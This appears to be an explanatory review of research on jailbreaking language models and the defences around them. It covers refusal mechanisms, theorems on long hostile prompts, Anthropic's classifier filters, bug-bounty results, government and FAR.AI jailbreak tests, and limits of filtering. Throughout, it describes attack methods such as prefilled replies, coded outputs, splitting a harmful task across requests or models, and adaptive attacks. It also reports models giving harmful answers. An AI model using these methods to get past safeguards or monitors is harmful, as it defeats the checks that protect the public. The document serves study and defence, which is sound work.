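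*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes two other revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. This agrees with *Any-Depth Alignment* and suggests that a developer could sometimes detect a successful jailbreak from the model's internal state.

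### A theorem about long prompts

These experiments leave open whether better training could remove the weakness altogether. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that making bad behaviour rare is not enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad one has weight *a* before anyone types a prompt, and training can make *a* very small.

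A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far is more typical of the bad generator, the model's next sentence is more likely to come from it, just as a detective shifts suspicion towards whoever best fits the clues. Suppose each sentence of the prompt adds *b* nats of evidence for the bad generator. A nat is a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the bad generator are

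*a* / (1 − *a*) × *e*^(*bn*).

Setting the odds to one and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln(1/*a*) / *b*.

If *a* = 0.000001, the bad generator starts with a weight of one in a million, and if *b* = 0.5, each sentence multiplies its odds by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 27.6, or about 28 sentences. The bad generator's weight rises abruptly, from about 2% after 20 sentences to 55% after 28 and more than 98% after 36.

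Safety training adds limited protection here because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the bad generator's rarity. If a developer makes the bad generator another million times rarer, the attacker needs about 55 sentences instead of 28.

The theorem itself concerns behaviour, which Wolf and colleagues score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It states that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within a small margin *ε* of the bad generator's level. The length they guarantee is (ln(1/*a*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4) / *b*, which in the example comes to about 35 sentences for a margin of 0.1. The proof rests on these assumptions:

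- The probability the model gives to any whole text is *a* times the bad generator's probability plus (1 − *a*) times the good one's, with *a* above zero.
- The bad generator's average score stays at or below some negative number after every possible prompt.
- On text written by the bad generator, the two generators' predictions for the next sentence differ by more than *b* nats on average, no matter how much text has come before.
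- Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question.

The first assumption is easy to meet, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The second and third are more demanding. A model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but it may not contain a generator that would keep behaving badly whatever text came before. If training made a model return to good behaviour after any text, the assumptions could not all hold and the theorem would not apply to it.

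Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad generator from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They then fed the copy's text to the original model, whose behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. They estimated *b* at around 20 nats for this behaviour, so the value of 0.5 in the example is very conservative. The default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

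The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but it tested disagreeableness, which is very different from weapons expertise. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it does not guarantee long, accurate instructions. It also leaves out the classifiers around the model and assumes that the prompt fits into the text the model can process. An attacker on a commercial chatbot would have to find suitable text without access to the bad generator, although the invented exchanges in many-shot jailbreaking seem to be a rough way of doing so.

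The attack is harder in a conversation because the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good generator, so the user has to add enough bad text to outweigh them.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training is partly counterproductive. It may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, in which case each sentence of a hostile prompt would have more effect. They estimated *b* to be five times higher in the safety-trained Llama model than in its pretrained version.

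### Why patches don't cover new attacks

Researchers found a similar problem in image recognition years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They could make a program label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such pictures are called adversarial examples. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers create these pictures while training the program and teach it the correct labels. This helps mainly against the kind of alteration used in training, and it tends to make the program less accurate on ordinary photographs.

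Developers of image classifiers can define the attack they are defending against, for example by assuming that no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Nobody has a comparable limit for rewordings of a request, since a poem and a plain question can ask for the same thing with hardly a word in common. Wei and colleagues add that a jailbreak brings out something the model can do, whereas an adversarial example causes a mistake. People can also usually read a jailbreak and reuse it for other requests.

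In their tests, every role-play attack on Claude v1.3 failed, and Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless request presented in the same way, and other kinds of attack still succeeded.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested more directly whether knowledge of old attacks helps with new ones. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and ran them on five open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether an attempt would succeed. Probes trained on examples of every method were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time for three of the models.

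The researchers then left one method out of the training examples and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had not had safety fine-tuning. If all jailbreaks worked by suppressing one shared signal, the probes should have been more accurate on unfamiliar methods. Their poor performance doesn't rule out a shared cause that these probes missed, but it suggests that defences trained only on known attacks may work poorly against new ones.

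A defence developed for one model may work poorly on another. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models and transferred prompt-based defences between them. The defences worked better when they came from a model that gave similar replies than from one by the same company. Xu and colleagues found fewer and less varied studies of defences than of attacks. They attribute this partly to the attacker's task being easier, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

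### What better training achieves

If developers usually train only the opening of a reply, they may be able to make models safer by training the rest too. Qi and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal, and trained the model further on these and on ordinary requests. The table shows how often three existing attacks produced harmful replies before and after this training.

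| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful reply supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a gibberish string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

A few hundred examples produced these large gains with little loss of general usefulness. On a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, Llama's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was greatest against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples, and smallest against the automated search, which is roughly what we would expect from mismatched generalisation. The researchers added the examples to a finished model because Meta had not published its training process, so they could not test the effect of using them from the start.

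This kind of training also matters for Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because it teaches the model to recover after harmful text. If the model always recovered, the theorem's assumptions would no longer hold. A model that still continues the harmful text 3% or 4% of the time is much safer, but the experiment doesn't show how it would behave after much longer hostile text.

Kirch and colleagues tried adjusting models' internal states while the models ran, without retraining them. They used their probes to push those states away from patterns associated with successful jailbreaks. The models then resisted harmful requests about as well as they did after conventional safety fine-tuning, with little loss of general ability. But they tested this on 100 plain harmful requests, not disguised ones.

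Developers can also train a model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the company's written safety policies and rewards it for working out how they apply to a request. This could reduce mismatched generalisation, because a model that first restates a request written as a poem in plain words turns it into the kind of request that safety training covers. It also applies the model's own abilities to the safety decision. Wei and colleagues had called for safeguards as capable as the model itself, because a less capable safeguard may fail to interpret an attack that the model can.

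The results described earlier give only mixed evidence that reasoning protects models against jailbreaks. In Hagendorff and colleagues' conversations, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gave in on little more than half as many requests as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so reasoning may account for only part of the difference. Zhao, Fu and colleagues' puzzle attack still worked on o4-mini nearly every time. A model generates its reasoning in response to the prompt, so an attacker who controls the prompt can influence the reasoning too.

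## Why do filters around the model not close the gaps?

Developers put safety classifiers around a model partly because safety training leaves the gaps just described. They train a classifier only to judge whether text is harmful, so flattery or a demand for a particular format should affect it less. But like the model, a classifier can encounter text unlike anything in its training. It also has to run fast enough for live conversation and let nearly all harmless requests through.

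### How Anthropic builds its filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Development starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, a filter might learn to flag chemistry in general.

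Next, a helpful-only model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software creates more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these with known jailbreak methods, and a model also writes new attacks. The researchers add harmless text from contractors. This gives them a large set of labelled examples without having to wait for real ones from criminals. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate more examples.

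They use the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the reply. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate is high enough.

The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one mistaken spike ruins a harmless answer. The training method takes this into account. Let *s*ₜ be the classifier's estimate after token *t*. The training software compares the correct label for the whole reply with

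*p*ₜ = (1 − *w*) × *s*ₜ + *w* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where *w* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first each token's estimate counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. By the end only the highest estimate so far counts, as it does when the filter is in use.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that extracted answers to ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a helpful-only model's answer on a checklist of harmful details. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, but the range is wide (3,242 to 7,417 hours), so their headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000".

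None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five. Participants exploited the grading in many of the best reports. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long replies that scored points because of their length.

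Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers of protection. Claude with safety training alone gave a successful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model scored only 16%, probably because participants had changed the meaning of so many questions to get them past the filters.

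The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a version that needed less compute, focused on chemical weapons, and was trained on many more examples of harmless content. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts using methods absent from its training examples. The protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

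These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that was too impractical to deploy, while the practical one was tested against a fixed set of attacks that could not be adapted when they failed. In the public challenge described earlier, four people got answers to all eight questions from a model protected by Anthropic's classifiers.

An imperfect filter can still provide a lot of protection if the attacker needs many answers. In a deliberately simple model, Sharma and colleagues gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent, the attacker has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project. In reality they aren't independent, because a technique that works on one question often works on the next, and a patient attacker can retry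 the steps that failed.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to reply in disguised language, which looked innocent to an output classifier that had not seen the prompt. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the prompt and reply together.

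Running this larger classifier on every reply meant the safeguards needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the researchers added a smaller first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first check can be overly sensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check, which the user never notices.

In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the main model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two scores:

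final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In tests on earlier jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier worked better together than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, this time by trying to get it to answer eight questions. In the table, a "serious" jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

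| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because serious jailbreaks were so rare. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If robustness had not improved and each attempt were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one.

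Most of the drop in refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system, did not come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare those two figures, but their rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Whether a bounty programme finds a jailbreak depends a good deal on who takes part. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty hunters had also found none for the earlier two-stage version, but outside experts later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

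### What changes when attacks face the whole product

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model with no filters around it, which makes the attacks look more dangerous than they would be against many products. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the difference. They used ten published attacks, seven models, six filters and 417 harmful requests. In the notation introduced earlier, let *F* be a filter that returns 1 when it blocks a text. A successful attack now has to meet three conditions:

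*F*(*T*(*P*)) = 0, *F*(*R*) = 0 and Judge(*R*, *P*) = true.

The disguised prompt and the reply must both get past the filter, and the reply must still serve the original request. The table gives some of the results for OpenAI's models. LlamaGuard is a filter from Meta, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter.

| Attack and target | Success on the bare model | Missed by OpenAI's moderation filter | Missed by LlamaGuard | Missed by o3 |
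|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adapted to the model, GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request hidden in a coding task, GPT-4o | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Gradual escalation, GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

The attack with the highest success rate on a model without filters was useless against most of the filters because its prompts were conspicuous. Attacks that looked more like ordinary requests got past the filters more often. The columns for missed attacks include attempts that the filter missed but the model refused, so they give an upper limit on the success rate. For example, the coding disguise could have succeeded against GPT-4o with OpenAI's filter at most 41% of the time.

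Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one of six filters, which is a generous test. A company would have to run all six to get that protection, and it would then block a harmless request if any one of them flagged it. PromptGuard, one of the six, caught almost every attack but also flagged all of the study's harmless prompts, which covered sensitive subjects such as the history of bomb technology. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged 6% of those prompts, and o3 flagged 14%.

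Some of the paper's figures conflict, so the overall pattern is clearer than the individual entries. For one attack, the paper reports that LlamaGuard caught 92% of prompts at the input stage, which should leave at most 8% missed at both the input and output stages, but it lists 21%.

Most of these attacks were also not designed to get past filters. An attacker who knows about a filter will change the prompt to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Xin and colleagues' results are therefore a good guide to what happens when someone copies an old jailbreak, but not to what a skilled attacker could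 do.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A developer could try to stop more attacks by making a filter stricter, but harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

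- Harmful requests caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Raising recall to 100% would catch one more harmful request but leave the 10,000 false alarms in place. Halving the false positive rate would raise the share of correct flags to only about 2%. A company can reasonably block a reply based on a flag, since a blocked user can usually rephrase the question. But it could not fairly ban everyone the filter flags, because about 99 of every 100 flags would be mistakes.

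False alarms are also more common on some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would probably be wrongly refused more often than the average user. Even when the refusal rate across all traffic is 0.05%, it can be much higher for people who use a model for sensitive but legitimate work.

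### Arguments that no filter can be complete

A security tester and a criminal can send the same request, as the earlier example of the pasted code showed. A filter that checks only the text must either help the criminal or obstruct the tester. This argument assumes that the text doesn't reliably reveal the request's purpose and that the filter has no other information. It is strongest for dual-use work such as cybersecurity, and much weaker for large-scale production of nerve agents, which hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot about. Developers can partly avoid this problem by vetting some users, or they can accept a safety margin that blocks both the tester and the criminal.

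Filters also work poorly when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a "mosaic prompt" and illustrate it with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ordinary programs do much of what ransomware does, so a filter that blocked every piece would make the model useless to programmers.

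The argument assumes that nobody connects the requests and that the user knows, or can find out, how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the model might sometimes supply the plan for combining them, but a filter could then detect the request for the plan, which is more suspicious than the requests for the pieces.

An attacker can split a task between models from different companies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had a capable model do the difficult but innocent parts of a task, while a weaker model that refused less did the easy but malicious parts. Neither model had to do anything that its own safeguards would have prevented. This works only if the hard parts can be separated from the malicious ones and look innocent. When they can, the capable model's developer may see nothing wrong, however good its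 filter is.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a user and a model share a code that the filter doesn't know, a filter that reads only the model's output can be certain of blocking forbidden content only by blocking everything. A harmful text written in code is still harmful, because the user can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some code turns the forbidden one into the permitted one, so any text the filter permits might carry forbidden content.

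The proof depends on the model following the code accurately, and models make mistakes, though tools for running programs help. It also shows that a harmful message is possible, but not that it is likely. A filter could block text that looks scrambled, though this would cause some false alarms. In practice, the user has to explain the code somewhere in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded replies, and an exchange classifier checks the explanation and the reply together.

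Using a large model as a filter is also slow and expensive. In Xin and colleagues' tests, o3 took about 250 times as long as LlamaGuard to check a conversation, and at $0.0096 per conversation, checking 10 million with o3 would cost about $96,000. Developers therefore prefer filters much smaller than the model they protect, but a small filter may miss a disguised request that the large model can decipher, as Wei and colleagues had warned.

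*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a theorem. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message cryptographically so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't speed it up. If the main model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't, a harmful instruction sealed inside an innocent-looking prompt can pass through the filter.

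Ball and colleagues show that, for any source of widely varied harmless prompts, there is some language model and some way of generating harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter cannot see inside the model while it runs. They also construct the model themselves and admit that it is contrived. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee for fast outside filters, but it does not show that anyone can attack Claude or ChatGPT this way.

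Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, and this one holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a business plan whose details subtly exclude certain customers. The result is less worrying for a weapon recipe, because an expert could recognise one by reading it.

Some experimental evidence fits the general concern. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones resisted jailbreaks better. The theorem's assumptions only partly apply to Anthropic's newest design, because its probe reads the main model's internal state and so can use some of that model's computation. This removes one obstacle in principle, but Kirch and colleagues' experiments suggest that a probe can still miss attacks unlike those in its training examples.

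### Monitoring across requests

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published in February 2026 by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack could defeat leading deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's and the input classifier on GPT-5. The attack is difficult to stop in any single conversation, but it sets off many flags while the attacker is developing it. The team therefore recommends that developers look for patterns across large batches of requests as well as judging each one.

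Repeated flags are much better evidence than a single flag. In the hypothetical service above, a harmless user has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each request. If false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more in 100 requests is less than one in ten million. Someone searching for a jailbreak might trigger five flags in a few minutes.

However, false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist might trip the same filter every working day, and the calculation would make that person look almost certainly guilty. A developer could have a person or a more powerful classifier review such accounts before banning anyone. Reviewers could check whether the user keeps rewording a blocked request, which a toxicologist has less reason to do.

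Banning an account stops an attack only if the attacker can't easily open another. An attacker with a hundred accounts can spread flagged prompts among them so that none stands out. Developers can respond by comparing prompts across accounts, since automated attacks tend to send many similar ones, and by asking for proof of identity before giving access to sensitive capabilities. Glukhov and colleagues had measures like these in mind when they argued that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem. Security engineers often can't make a system impossible to break into, so they control who has access and monitor what those people do.

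Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. If it deletes conversations after a week, it can't connect a question from March with another from May. But stored conversations can include medical worries and trade secrets, and a thief or a court might obtain them. Keeping only the flagged conversations for longer would reduce that risk and probably preserve most of the evidence of an automated search. It would do little against someone who combines the answers to harmless requests, because those requests may never be flagged.

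Bug bounties let a developer learn about some weaknesses before criminals use them. During the 2025 programme, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from an error in the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier had correctly flagged it. Tests of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, a modest sum if the alternative is finding such an error after a real attack. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have attracted stronger attacks. Participants were paid for answers with half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to try for more.

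Once developers know about a jailbreak, they can retrain the classifier with examples of the technique. Sharma and colleagues expect people to keep finding new weaknesses, and call for rapid patching and monitoring alongside the filters. A patch is most useful if it covers the whole technique. Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT that a jailbreak blocked only in its original wording can work again after small changes.

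## How hard are today's models to jailbreak?

Skilled testers can still jailbreak leading models, but it takes them anywhere from minutes to many hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies observed that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and sometimes very hard in companies' papers. Both impressions can be accurate, because the safeguards against toxic writing are usually weaker than those against questions about biological weapons.

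### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. Its researchers look for universal jailbreaks and report them so that the companies can fix them. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information that was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

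The researchers measure a model's resistance by how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies calls a rough metric. They compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The older model took them ten minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies considers this real progress. But the researchers used an already public attack on the older model and had to invent one for the newer model, so the 40-fold difference partly reflects the extra time needed to develop a new attack. They expect a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

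Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies often build extra monitoring for one kind of misuse, which doesn't protect against other kinds, and they can be stricter about subjects with few legitimate uses. Safeguards also differ between companies. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and about five hours for another's. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because anyone who downloads one can switch off its filters, and the developer can't patch the copy.

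There is good evidence that capability alone doesn't protect a model from jailbreaks, although some people expected it to. Using data from a public competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, the institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a standard capability test. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks, but this claim rests more on his team's experience of working with the companies than on these data.

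The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the fix worked.

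OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, describes several rounds of testing in which the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, and that the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones. The result is more credible because a company gains little by publishing it.

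OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best jailbreak it found initially got the model to complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, with all safeguards running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none with the same jailbreak. The institute's researchers and OpenAI's software used different information and different measures of success, so their results aren't directly comparable, but it seems that a very large automated search can miss attacks that skilled people find within hours.

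### Putting a price on an attack

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software that recombined them into a wide range of attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. From the results, they calculated how much someone with the same software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for being universal.

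| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for cyber alone, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

$14,000 is about 240 times $58, and the true gap could be larger because the search never succeeded against Fable 5 or Sol. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the weakest model within reach. This is true only for tasks the weaker model can do. If Fable 5 could complete a difficult cyberattack and Grok 4.5 could not, Fable 5's safeguards would still matter a great deal, no matter how little it cost to jailbreak Grok.

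FAR.AI describes its prices as optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The researchers also tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. The prices are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a jailbreak would cost. They are convincing evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection against known types of attack, since Fable 5 and Sol withstood the same ones.

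### Why GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, while the AI Security Institute found one in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. These results are compatible because the two groups ran very different tests.

FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques, while the institute's researchers could invent new ones, study why an attempt had failed, and change their approach. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* showed how much that freedom matters.

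The institute also had information that ordinary users lack. OpenAI gave the institute's researchers the exact wording of its safety policies, the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block a reply, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone using ChatGPT might see only that a request had failed. OpenAI provided the extra information because it makes testing more productive. An outsider without it would probably need longer than the few hours the institute often took, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

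The results also depend on when each group tested. The institute attacked versions of the safeguards that OpenAI was still repairing. FAR.AI published its results 20 days after launch, so it presumably tested the repaired versions.

The $14,000 is therefore an estimate of what one search method costs, not the minimum cost of jailbreaking GPT-5.6. A skilled person might do it for less, or might fail without the institute's access. The same caution applies to Fable 5, because the disputed finding that led to its suspension in June 2026 could be genuine without being a universal jailbreak.

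### An automated campaign against Claude

Both groups concentrated on universal jailbreaks, whereas Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often an automated attacker can get any harmful answer. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech and copyright infringement to malware.

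Five AI models from different companies then judged the apparent successes. Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. The table covers the two kinds of attack he ran in full against all three models: an automated search that revises its prompts, and a single persuasive rewording.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
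| Persuasive rewording succeeded | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply (both attacks) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Automated search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasive rewording, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against automated jailbreak searches came from returning no reply. When Fable 5 did reply, the search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so success rates that include those attempts describe the protection better than rates that exclude them. The rates that exclude them suggest that Fable 5 would lose much of this advantage if Anthropic made it reply more often without other improvements.

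Fable 5.1 resisted attacks less well than Fable 5, especially persuasion. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the difference. He points out that a stronger attacker should have made both attacks more effective, yet persuasion succeeded 18 times as often as before and automated search less than twice as often. He is confident about the direction of the change but not its size. On child safety, automated search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%). If resistance can change this much between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, these results are weak evidence about a different model such as GPT-6 Astra.

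Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". His results support this if "breakable" means that an attacker who tries thousands of requests will get harmful answers to some of them. He confirmed 620 such answers from Fable 5, including some from attacks that he didn't run in full against every model. But the software wrote a new attack for each request, and most requests failed. An attacker who needs one particular answer is much less likely to succeed, and one who needs 20 related answers is less likely still. The results are therefore consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

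In cybersecurity, the two main attacks together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. Fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it or using stock role-play, succeeded less than 0.2% of the time against either model. The tests left out some of the protections around a commercial product, such as output filters and monitoring, and Franco expects that these would lower the rates further.

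### Why success rates are hard to compare

Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak test as an attack success rate. When they allow several attempts at each request, they commonly calculate it as

success rate = requests with at least one successful reply / requests tested.

Researchers measuring an attack's success rate have to choose the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, and any of these choices can change the result greatly. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently in repeated tests and may not transfer to other models.

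The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on which requests are used to test it. Franco's two main attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and about 1% of attempts about privacy. A test set with many questions about manipulation would therefore produce a high average success rate, even if the model never gave useful help with a weapon.

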